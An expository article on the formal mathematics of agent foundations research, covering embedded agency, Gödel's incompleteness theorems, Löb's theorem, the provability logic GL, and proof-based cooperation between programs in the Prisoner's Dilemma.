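# The formal mathematics used in agent foundations research

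## Agents inside the world they reason about, and the logic needed to study them

Agent foundations research looks for mathematical definitions and theorems that describe what an agent is, how it should form beliefs and make decisions, and when it can trust itself or another agent. "Agent" covers anything that takes in information and acts toward a goal, from a person to a ten-line computer program. The mathematics comes mostly from logic, computability theory and probability. Much of the early work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, whose staff worried that people might build machines smarter than themselves without understanding what those machines would do.

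*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists the fourteen technical problems that shaped the field, eight of which concern reliable reasoning. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things an agent's goals refer to (diamonds, say) inside a world model that uses quite different terms. Two problems concern counterfactuals. One is to give a general account of what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, and the other is the special case of logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not in fact give. Two more concern logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth or falsity follows from what the reasoner knows but that it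 has not worked out. They are how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can approximate sensible probabilities for such statements, and what probabilities it should start from. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. The last problem is the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem, a result about what a system can prove about its own proofs, makes it difficult for an agent to prove that a successor with the same reasoning is trustworthy.

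Of the remaining six problems, three concern tolerating designers' mistakes. Corrigibility means accepting correction. Utility indifference would let operators switch an agent's goals without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the switch. Domesticity means having little impact on the world. The other three concern giving an agent the right goals. They are how to build world models with several levels of description, how to detect what a set of training examples leaves ambiguous, and how to model the operator whose wishes the agent should follow. The agenda also includes a problem for philosophers, which is what to do when uncertain about what one ought to do.

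Soares and Fallenstein used an analogy with chess to defend starting with theory. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies. Nobody can complete that search, but it defines what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar definition for reasoning in general. They conceded that people might reach superintelligence with heuristics they barely understood, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align the result with human interests.

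### Outside the environment and inside it

Standard models of rational choice put the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. The best-known formal model of a dualistic agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal learner that weighs every computable environment and is itself uncomputable. The paper's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the real world she reasons about and smaller than it.

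Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, gives a toy program in which the agent is a piece of the universe. A simplified version:

```
def universe():
    result = {1: "low", 2: "medium", 3: "high"}
    return result[agent()]

def agent():
    belief = {"low": 1, "medium": 3, "high": 2}
    return belief["high"]
```

The agent looks up the action it believes leads to the high outcome. Its belief is wrong, so the agent returns 2 and the universe returns "medium".

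It seems obvious that the agent should have chosen 3, and 3 is also the right choice under the usual theory of choice. In this theory, a utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Such a function exists if the agent's preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms. The expected utility of an action a is the average of these numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome given a, Σ P(o | a) · U(o), and the agent should take the action with the highest expected utility.

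The function `agent()` is fixed code that returns 2 on every run, so anyone who knows the code gives action 3 probability zero, and conditioning on "given a" for that action means dividing by zero. A programmer looking at the screen can imagine swapping in a different `agent()`. But *Embedded Agency* points out that the programmer has already divided the universe into an agent and a remainder that could hold a different agent, which is most of the work of defining what would happen if the agent acted differently. Emmy is inside the universe and has no one to make that division for her.

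The physical world has no predefined boundary between an agent and its environment. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm had to build an oscillator. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the "relevant" components would have ruled that solution out, because it would have fixed the boundary between the device and its surroundings in advance. A world large enough to contain the agent may also contain copies or good predictors of it, which makes it unclear which events count as the agent's own action.

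An agent that is smaller than its world faces a different problem. Suppose the agent runs `universe()` before it acts, to see what will happen. That call runs `agent()`, which calls `universe()` again, and so on, so none of the calls ever returns. Storing a complete description of the universe instead doesn't help, because the description would have to include both the agent and itself. Textbook Bayesian learning starts with a list of complete possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with the evidence. Emmy can't store a complete description of even one such world, so her list can't include the true one.

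Self-reference remains a problem even for an agent with plenty of memory. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at the map and deliberately build something different, so no map can be accurate. An agent whose predictions affect the outcomes it is predicting can face the same problem, as can two players who each try to outguess the other.

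*Embedded Agency* sorts these difficulties into four areas: decision theory, world models that fit inside the agent, delegating goals to a smarter successor, and conflict between an agent and its subsystems. These areas overlap a good deal with the 2014 list. The table lists the questions on which people have proved the most, along with the mathematics used for each.

| Question | Mathematics |
|---|---|
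| Can programs that read each other's code cooperate? | Provability logic, the rules for what a system proves about its own proofs |
| When can an agent trust its successor? | Proofs of soundness, ordinals and large cardinals |
| How likely is a statement that nobody has proved or refuted? | Probability distributions over logical sentences |
| How can an agent learn about a world that contains it? | Universal induction, oracles, and sets of probability distributions |
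| What would happen if the agent acted otherwise? | Proof search and logical counterfactuals |
| What form should a world model take? | Partitions, causal graphs and hidden variables |

### Peano Arithmetic and what it can express

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* requires that a mechanical procedure can tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules, so a computer can check any proposed proof. Agent foundations most often uses Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA has a handful of axioms about "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. Induction counts as infinitely many axioms, one for each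 property that the language can express, but a mechanical procedure can still recognize each one. "PA proves φ", written PA ⊢ φ, means that there is a proof of φ from these axioms.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which for PA means true of the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness implies consistency, but the converse fails. A system is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation.

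A theory of numbers can express statements about programs because numbers can encode text. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains Kurt Gödel's scheme. Each symbol gets a number, such as 1 for "0" and 5 for "=". The string "0=0" then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and using these as exponents of successive primes gives 2¹ · 3⁵ · 5¹ = 2430. Factoring 2430 recovers the string. The same method turns a proof, which is a sequence of sentences, into one very large number, and it also works for source code and the record of a program's run. Any scheme works as long as a machine can translate in both directions. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the numeral of φ's code.

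"`agent()` returns 2" is therefore a sentence of arithmetic, meaning that some number encodes a complete run of this code ending in 2. PA proves every true sentence of this form, because the run is finite and can be checked step by step in PA. So PA proves that `universe()` returns "medium". But PA also proves "if `agent()` returns 3, then `universe()` returns low", since in classical logic an if-then sentence with a false first half is true. An agent that compared its options using such sentences could reject the best one.

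Since a computer can check proofs, arithmetic can also express "n encodes a proof of the sentence with code m", using a formula Prf(n, m). We define the provability operator □ by letting □φ be the sentence ∃n Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝), which is true exactly when φ has a proof in PA. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* notes that this notation is slightly misleading, because □φ contains only the code number of φ, not φ itself.

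□φ is a sentence in PA's own language, which PA may or may not prove, whereas "PA proves φ" is a statement about PA made from outside. If PA proves φ, then it also proves □φ, because the proof of φ can be checked within PA. But when φ has no proof in PA, ¬□φ is true, and nothing so far guarantees that PA can prove ¬□φ.

### A program that searches for proofs about itself

Now replace the agent with one that acts on what it can prove:

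```
def agent():
    for proof in all_PA_proofs():
        if proof ends in "agent() never returns":
            return 1
```

The loop goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each is a valid proof. Let G be the sentence "`agent()` never returns". The program returns if and only if G has a proof. This follows from the code and is provable in PA, so PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

It may look like cheating for the code to mention its own behavior. The diagonal lemma shows that it isn't: for every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝). An English version of the trick is the sentence

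"makes an unprovable sentence when it follows its own quotation" makes an unprovable sentence when it follows its own quotation.

This attributes unprovability to the result of putting the quoted phrase after its own quotation, and that result is the whole sentence. To do the same in arithmetic, let the diagonalization of a formula F(x) be F(⌜F(x)⌝), the formula with its own code put in for x. A simple program computes the code of the diagonalization from the code of the formula, so arithmetic has a formula Diag(x, y) for that operation. Given A, let F(x) be ∃y(Diag(x, y) ∧ A(y)), meaning that the diagonalization of formula x has property A. Let D be the diagonalization of F. Then D is equivalent to the claim that the diagonalization of F, which is D itself, has property A. The lemma provides only an equivalence provable in PA, not sameness of meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy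 stresses, so the common gloss that D "talks about itself" goes beyond the lemma.

Suppose PA proves G. Then the proof-searching agent eventually finds the proof and returns 1. Because that run is finite, PA also proves that the program returns, which is ¬G, so PA is inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, the search goes on forever, and G is true. If PA is sound, it doesn't prove ¬G either, because ¬G is false. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for PA. J. Barkley Rosser later used a modified sentence to show that consistency alone is enough to guarantee a sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove. The result holds for every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, so adding G as an axiom only creates a new system with a new unprovable sentence.

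The theorem does not show that some truths are beyond all proof. The argument just given established that G is true, on the assumption that PA is consistent. The obvious next step is to let PA use that assumption itself. Write ⊥ for some plain falsehood such as ¬(0=0), so that ¬□⊥ expresses PA's consistency. Three facts about □ are needed. If PA ⊢ φ then PA ⊢ □φ; PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), because joining two proofs makes a longer one; and PA proves □φ → □□φ. With these, PA can go through the following steps:

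1. G ↔ ¬□G, from the code of the program.
2. □G → □¬□G, from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □G → □□G, by the third fact.
4. □G → □⊥, because □G and ¬□G together give a contradiction.
5. ¬□⊥ → G, from lines 4 and 1.

If PA proved ¬□⊥, then by line 5 it would also prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency (the second incompleteness theorem).

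The theorem implies that an agent reasoning only in PA can never prove that a search for a proof will fail, though it can learn that a proof exists by finding it. Everything follows from a contradiction, so PA proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ, and hence ¬□φ → ¬□⊥. A proof in PA of ¬□φ, for any φ, would therefore yield a proof in PA of its own consistency, which the theorem rules out.

The second theorem also supplies a system that is consistent but unsound: PA with □⊥ added as an axiom. This system is consistent, since otherwise PA would refute □⊥ and so prove its own consistency. Yet it falsely proves that PA contains a contradiction and that the proof-searching agent above eventually returns 1. For each number of steps, it also proves that the agent has not returned by then. No finite observation would expose the error, so consistency is a weak requirement for a reasoner that one intends to trust.

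An agent working in the language of PA cannot express soundness, the claim that everything PA proves is true, in a single sentence. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true sentences of arithmetic. If a formula True(x) did, the diagonal lemma would give a sentence L equivalent to ¬True(⌜L⌝), which is the liar paradox. The closest the agent can get is the list of sentences □φ → φ, one for each φ.

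### The halting problem

The proof-searching agent runs forever, and it would be convenient to have a program that detects such cases. Suppose `halts(p)` always gave the right answer about whether program p eventually returns, and consider an agent that consults it about itself:

```
def agent():
    if halts(agent): loop forever
    else: return 1
```

The agent loops if `halts` outputs yes and returns if it outputs no. The output is wrong in both cases, so no such program exists. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* reaches the same conclusion by listing all algorithms and defining a function that differs from the n-th algorithm on input n.

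The undecidability of the halting problem gives a second proof of incompleteness. If PA were sound and complete, one could decide whether any program halts by searching in parallel for a proof that it does and a proof that it doesn't, until one is found. Undecidability also means that a proof-searching agent has no general rule for when to give up, because no computable function of a sentence's length bounds the length of its shortest proof.

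The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but some programs are still predictable. For example, a proof of a few lines in PA settles the first `agent()`. The theorem limits an embedded agent when the things it has to predict include other reasoners as complicated as itself.

### Two uses of set theory

Nearly every paper in the field uses set theory, mostly as basic vocabulary. The agent's options form a set, {1, 2, 3}. The dictionary `result` is a function, which assigns one outcome to each option. A partition divides a set into pieces that do not overlap and leave nothing out. For example, the question "does the universe return high?" partitions the possible worlds into those where it does and those where it doesn't. Soares recommends set theory as a first subject for newcomers because most of modern mathematics uses this vocabulary. The vocabulary takes an afternoon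 or two to learn and doesn't involve the deeper questions about infinite sets.

Set theory also has its own axioms, and the standard system is ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). ZFC is much stronger than PA. It proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that the proof-searching agent never returns. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, but one can add that as a new axiom, then add the consistency of the enlarged system, and so on. After all the finite stages, one can combine their axioms and continue the process. The stages are numbered by ordinals, which extend the finite numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ω, ω + 1, and so on. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* follows the process up to the Church–Kleene ordinal, beyond which no program can describe the ordering of the stages.

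Large cardinal axioms give bigger increases in strength. They assert that some sets have infinite sizes so great that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove such sets exist. One of the weakest of these axioms, that an inaccessible cardinal exists, already implies that ZFC is consistent. An agent that wants to prove its successor's reasoning consistent needs stronger axioms than its successor has, and ordinals and large cardinals measure how much stronger.

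## Löb's theorem and the logic of provability

An agent that reasons in PA can express trust in its own proofs only through a separate sentence □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ") for each φ. All of these sentences are true, because PA is sound. But Löb's theorem (1955) shows that PA proves □φ → φ only when it proves φ.

Martin Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. A small change to the proof-searching agent turns it into a question about a program:

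```
def agent():
    for proof in all_PA_proofs():
        if proof ends in "agent() returns":
            return 1
```

The earlier program searched for a proof that it never returns, and it must run forever if PA is consistent. This program searches for a proof that it does return. Let H be the sentence "`agent()` returns". The code gives PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, which is compatible with the program either finding a proof of H and returning, or finding none and running forever. Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that, like H, is equivalent to its own provability. By Löb's theorem, PA proves H, so the program finds a proof and returns.

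### The derivability conditions

The proof needs only three facts about □, which also appeared in the proof of the second incompleteness theorem. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a version of them in 1939, and Löb simplified it. For all sentences φ and χ:

- Necessitation: if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- Distribution: PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Internal necessitation: PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first two are easy, since PA can check a given proof and join two proofs into one. Internal necessitation is harder because it requires carrying out the argument for necessitation inside PA, which takes about a dozen pages according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook.

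Necessitation applies only to sentences PA proves, so it does not give φ → □φ for every φ. Some sentences of that form are false. For example, ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥ is false because ¬□⊥ is true but PA doesn't prove it.

Whether the conditions hold depends on how provability is defined, not only on which sentences are provable. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) discusses an alternative definition that goes back to Rosser. A sentence φ is Rosser-provable if some number codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If PA is consistent, exactly the same sentences are provable and Rosser-provable. Yet PA proves that ⊥ is not Rosser-provable, because ¬⊥ has a proof in PA, and PA can prove, case by case, that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of ⊥. So Rosser's definition must violate one of the conditions. This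 kind of consistency proof gives no reason to trust PA, since it would also work if PA contained a contradiction with a very long proof.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem: if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. Every line below is a theorem of PA, given the hypothesis.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). Necessitation puts a □ in front of the left-to-right half of line 1.
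3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). By distribution, a proof of ψ would yield a proof of "if ψ is provable, then φ".
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This is distribution again, applied to the implication inside the second box.
5. □ψ → □□ψ. By internal necessitation, a proof of ψ would yield a proof that ψ is provable.
6. □ψ → □φ. Lines 4 and 5 together show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ.
7. □φ → φ. This is the hypothesis, which the argument has not needed until now.
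8. □ψ → φ. Chain lines 6 and 7.
9. ψ. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so the left-hand side follows.
10. □ψ. PA has now proved ψ, so necessitation applies.
11. φ. Combine lines 8 and 10.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares the argument with Curry's paradox, which seems to prove any claim, such as that Santa Claus is real. Let S be the sentence "Santa Claus is real if S is true". Suppose S is true. Then the conditional holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus is real. This reasoning shows that if S is true, Santa Claus is real, which is what S says. So S is true, and Santa Claus is real. The paradox depends on the assumption that "A is true" and A always imply each other. PA has no truth predicate, and for provability the step from □φ to φ is available only as a hypothesis. Löb's theorem shows that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

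The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥.

Conversely, Löb's theorem can be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, an approach some readers find more intuitive. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged system proves ¬□φ, meaning that PA does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the consistency of PA with ¬φ added, so the enlarged system proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves φ.

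MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced an introduction to Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, explains that so many of the institute's papers cite the theorem because it is a basic example of what happens when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The theorem makes some programs cooperate, such as FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It also causes the Löbian obstacle when an agent tries to verify a successor.

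### GL, the modal logic of provability

None of these arguments looked inside φ or used any facts about addition. GL (for Gödel and Löb) is a logic that keeps □ and drops the arithmetic. Its formulas consist of letters p, q, …, the falsehood ⊥, the usual connectives, and □. Its axioms are all formulas of these forms:

- tautologies of propositional logic
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B)
- □(□A → A) → □A, Löb's axiom

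The provability logic GL has two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from A infer □A. Internal necessitation, □A → □□A, need not be an axiom, because one can derive it by substituting A ∧ □A for A in Löb's axiom.

Löb's axiom is Löb's theorem formalized inside PA, and it can be proved by applying the theorem to the axiom itself. Let λ be the axiom □(□A → A) → □A. Assume □λ and □(□A → A). Internal necessitation gives □□(□A → A), and distribution with □λ then gives □□A. Distribution with □(□A → A) gives □A. So PA proves □λ → λ, and by Löb's theorem it proves λ. When A is ⊥, the axiom is equivalent to □¬□⊥ → □⊥, which means that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent.

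One translates a formula of GL into arithmetic by replacing each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and reading □ as provability in PA. Every translation of a theorem of GL is a theorem of PA. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976, that if every translation of a formula is a theorem of PA, then the formula is a theorem of GL. GL's short list of axioms is therefore enough to derive every general law of provability that PA can prove.

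Solovay's proof relies on a description of GL in terms of possible worlds. A model has a set of worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds are accessible from each world, and a truth value for every letter at every world. The formula □A is true at a world exactly when A is true at all the worlds accessible from it. In 1971 Krister Segerberg proved that GL proves A exactly when A is true at every world of every finite model in which the accessibility relation is transitive and no world is accessible from itself. For example, suppose exactly two other worlds are accessible from a world w, and p is true at one of them and false at the other. Then □p and □¬p are both false at w, so GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p.

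Now suppose that GL does not prove A, so A is false at the root of some finite tree of worlds. Solovay defined a function that starts just below the root and goes through the proofs in PA one by one. When it reaches a proof that it will not settle at a world w visible from where it is, it moves to w. This definition refers to proofs about the function itself, which the diagonal lemma permits. The sentences "the function settles at w" represent the tree in arithmetic and give a translation of A that fails if the function settles at the root. If PA proved this translation, it would also prove that the function does not settle at the root, so the function would move there or further up. It would then settle at some world in the tree where PA had proved that it wouldn't. This is impossible if PA is sound, so PA does not prove the translation.

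Applying the theorem to □p ∨ □¬p gives a sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove. *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) states a stronger form, in which a single choice of sentences for the letters turns every formula that GL cannot prove into a sentence that PA cannot prove.

Solovay's second theorem characterizes the laws of provability that are true, whether or not PA can prove them. They are the formulas derivable from the theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, using only the rule that infers B from A and A → B. Keeping GL's other rule, which infers □A from A, would make the system inconsistent. From □⊥ → ⊥ it would give □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom would then give □⊥, and ⊥ would follow. Saitou and Noguchi checked both of Solovay's theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

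GL is the provability logic of many systems besides PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, it is enough for a system to have a modest amount of induction and exponentiation and never to prove that a search succeeds when it fails. PA and a much stronger system such as ZFC therefore have the same provability logic if both meet these conditions. A consistent system that proves that a failing search succeeds can have a different logic. For example, PA with □⊥ added proves its own inconsistency, and its provability logic is GL plus □⊥.

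### Calculating on a chain of worlds

No program can decide what PA proves in general, but a program can decide what GL proves, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. For sentences without letters, the calculation is easy enough to do by hand. Number the worlds 0, 1, 2, … and let each world see all the worlds with smaller numbers. World 0 sees nothing. The following function computes the truth value of A at world n:

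```
def value(A, n):
    if A is "⊥":     return False
    if A is "B → C": return not value(B, n) or value(C, n)
    if A is "□B":    return all(value(B, m) for m in range(n))
```

A chain is enough because whether a formula without letters is true at a world depends only on the world's rank, which is the length of the longest path starting there. A world of rank n can reach only worlds of smaller rank, and at least one of each, just like world n of the chain.

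Start with □⊥. At world 0 it is true, since there is no visible world where ⊥ could fail. Every other world sees world 0, where ⊥ is false, so □⊥ is false there. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ has the opposite values. The rest of the table works the same way:

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
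| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |

PA proves a letterless sentence exactly when the sentence is true at every world. The sentence's truth value stops changing once the world's number reaches the maximum depth of nested boxes in the sentence, so checking finitely many worlds is enough. Given that PA is sound, this final value is the sentence's actual truth value. So ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent, is true, but PA doesn't prove it because it is false at world 0. □⊥ and □¬□⊥ have the same truth value at every world, so PA proves that they are equivalent, meaning that PA is inconsistent if and only if PA proves its own consistency.

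The table also shows how much stronger than PA a system must be to prove a given sentence. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use a sequence of systems in which PA+1 is PA plus the consistency of PA, PA+2 adds the consistency of PA+1, and so on. Each step removes one world from the bottom of the chain, so a letterless sentence that is true from world n onward is a theorem of PA+n. For example, PA+1 proves ¬□⊥, which is true from world 1 onward.

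### Solving self-referential definitions

The same calculation works when a sentence refers to itself, provided that every self-reference lies under a □. For example, the Gödel sentence satisfies p ↔ ¬□p. At world 0, □p is true whatever p is, so p is false. World 0 is accessible from every later world, so at those worlds □p is false and p is true. This row of truth values is the same as the row for ¬□⊥, so the Gödel sentence is provably equivalent to the consistency statement.

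| Definition of p | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□p (Gödel) | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ |
| □p (Henkin) | true | true | true | ¬⊥ |
| □¬p ("my negation is provable") | true | false | false | □⊥ |

Each row can be filled in only one way, because the value of p at a world depends only on its values at earlier worlds. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the general theorem in 1975. If every p in a formula A(p) lies under a □, then there is a formula D, whose letters all occur in A(p) and do not include p, such that GL ⊢ D ↔ A(D), and any two solutions are provably equivalent. Algorithms exist for finding D. The restriction on p is needed, because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p.

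The fixed point theorem also identifies the self-referential sentence ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem. Its definition, ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), has the solution □φ → φ, because Löb's axiom makes □(□φ → φ) equivalent to □φ. So ψ is equivalent to the hypothesis of Löb's theorem. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* notes that the result extends to several formulas at once, which is needed when two programs refer to each other.

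### What GL leaves out

In GL, □φ is true if φ has a proof of any length. Saitou and Noguchi prove that some provable sentences have only enormous proofs. They use a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof with a code below N". If it had such a proof, it would be false, which soundness rules out. So it is true, and PA can prove it by checking all the numbers below N, but every proof has a code of at least N. They let N grow as a tower of exponentials. For an input of 3, N is 2²⁵⁶, and for an input such as a billion, no human could write down or read the proof. For agents with limited time, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem that accounts for proof length.

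GL doesn't identify the proof either. The Logic of Proofs, which Sergei Artemov developed from an idea of Gödel's, does so by replacing □F with t:F, meaning "t is a proof of F" (*On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, 2014). GL also has no degrees of confidence, so it gives an agent no reason to think a sentence likely or unlikely when PA neither proves nor refutes it, or when the agent has not found its proof yet.

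Many statements about programs begin with "for every input" or "at every step", but GL has no quantifiers, and they are hard to add. Let A(x) be "x does not code a proof of ⊥". PA proves A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, each by a direct check, but it does not prove ∀x A(x), which states PA's own consistency. So one cannot move "for every x" from outside □ to inside it. In 1986 Valery Vardanyan proved that no program can list the quantified laws of provability whose translations PA always proves, so no quantified counterpart of GL with a computable set of axioms captures them all.

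### Provability, belief and knowledge

Logicians also use □ to mean "the agent knows that" or "the agent believes that". Ahrenbach (2024) recounts Raymond Smullyan's parallel between systems that prove sentences and logicians who believe them. Under this reading, the Gödel sentence becomes "the agent does not believe this sentence". However, the usual axioms for knowledge and belief differ from those of GL.

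Logics of knowledge normally include □A → A, since nobody can know something false. GL proves □A → A only when it proves A, and adding the principle for every A makes GL inconsistent. Some logics of knowledge and belief also assume ¬□A → □¬□A, which says that an agent who doesn't believe A believes that it doesn't believe A. Adding this to GL makes □⊥ provable, because ¬□⊥ would then imply □¬□⊥, and GL proves that □¬□⊥ implies □⊥.

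Löb's axiom is equally odd as a law of belief. Suppose a patient believes that if she believed she would recover, she would recover. The axiom implies that she already believes she will recover. Real patients can believe the conditional and still doubt that they will recover, and logics of belief do not normally include the axiom. They can omit it because their □ is an operator on formulas and they have no diagonal lemma to produce self-referential sentences. An agent that stores its beliefs as text and can do arithmetic on that text does have a diagonal lemma. If its beliefs are also closed under logic and satisfy the three derivability conditions, Löb's theorem applies to them.

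## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

When a program's action depends on what it can prove about another program, Löb's theorem can determine what both programs do. Most work on this uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* uses these payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

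| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point, when each could have had 2 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

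Suppose now that each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). A player who switches to a different program may then change the opponent's action too. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this game in 2004 and defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. But so are two copies of the following program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot:

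```
def CliqueBot(X):
    if X == source_code(CliqueBot): return C
    return D
```

The two copies cooperate, and each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1.

CliqueBot is fragile, though. If someone adds a comment to one copy or translates it into another programming language, both programs defect. A list of approved opponents would help a little, but someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

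### FairBot and PrudentBot

FairBot searches for a proof about the opponent's behavior instead of comparing code:

```
def FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C": return C
    return D
```

No program can do this exactly, because a search through all proofs never ends if the required proof doesn't exist. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat FairBot as a formula of arithmetic that is true of X if and only if the proof exists.

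If FairBot cooperated with a program that defected against it, PA would have proved something false. So FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates while its opponent defects. Two copies of an unexploitable program that cooperates with itself form a program equilibrium. If one player switches to another program and the opponent still cooperates, the new program must be cooperating too, so it earns 2. If the opponent defects, the new program earns at most 1.

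It is less obvious that FairBot cooperates with itself, since each copy cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Suppose two people have written FairBot in different languages. Let a be the sentence that the first program cooperates with the second, and b the sentence that the second cooperates with the first. The definitions give a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, and PA can reason as follows:

1. □(a ∧ b) → □a ∧ □b, because a proof of both sentences yields a proof of each.
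2. □a ∧ □b → b ∧ a, by the two definitions.
3. □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b), from lines 1 and 2.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b, so both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first found this result, in an unpublished draft. The two programs don't need to use the same formal system. They still cooperate if both systems extend some common system (prove everything it proves), and the common system can carry out the argument above and prove that the other two extend it. For example, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

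FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 where it could have had 3. One might call that decent behavior. Barasz and colleagues disagree, and give the example of someone with a cold whose virus could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by going out and infecting their friends. PrudentBot avoids the problem by also checking what its opponent does against DefectBot, which always defects:

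```
def PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D": return C
    return D
```

The table gives the outcome of every match among the four programs, with the row program's action first.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | D, D |
| PrudentBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, D |
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D |
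| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, C | D, D |

The matches with DefectBot are easy because PA is sound, so it cannot prove the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, and PA+1 is also sound, so PA+1 cannot prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot.

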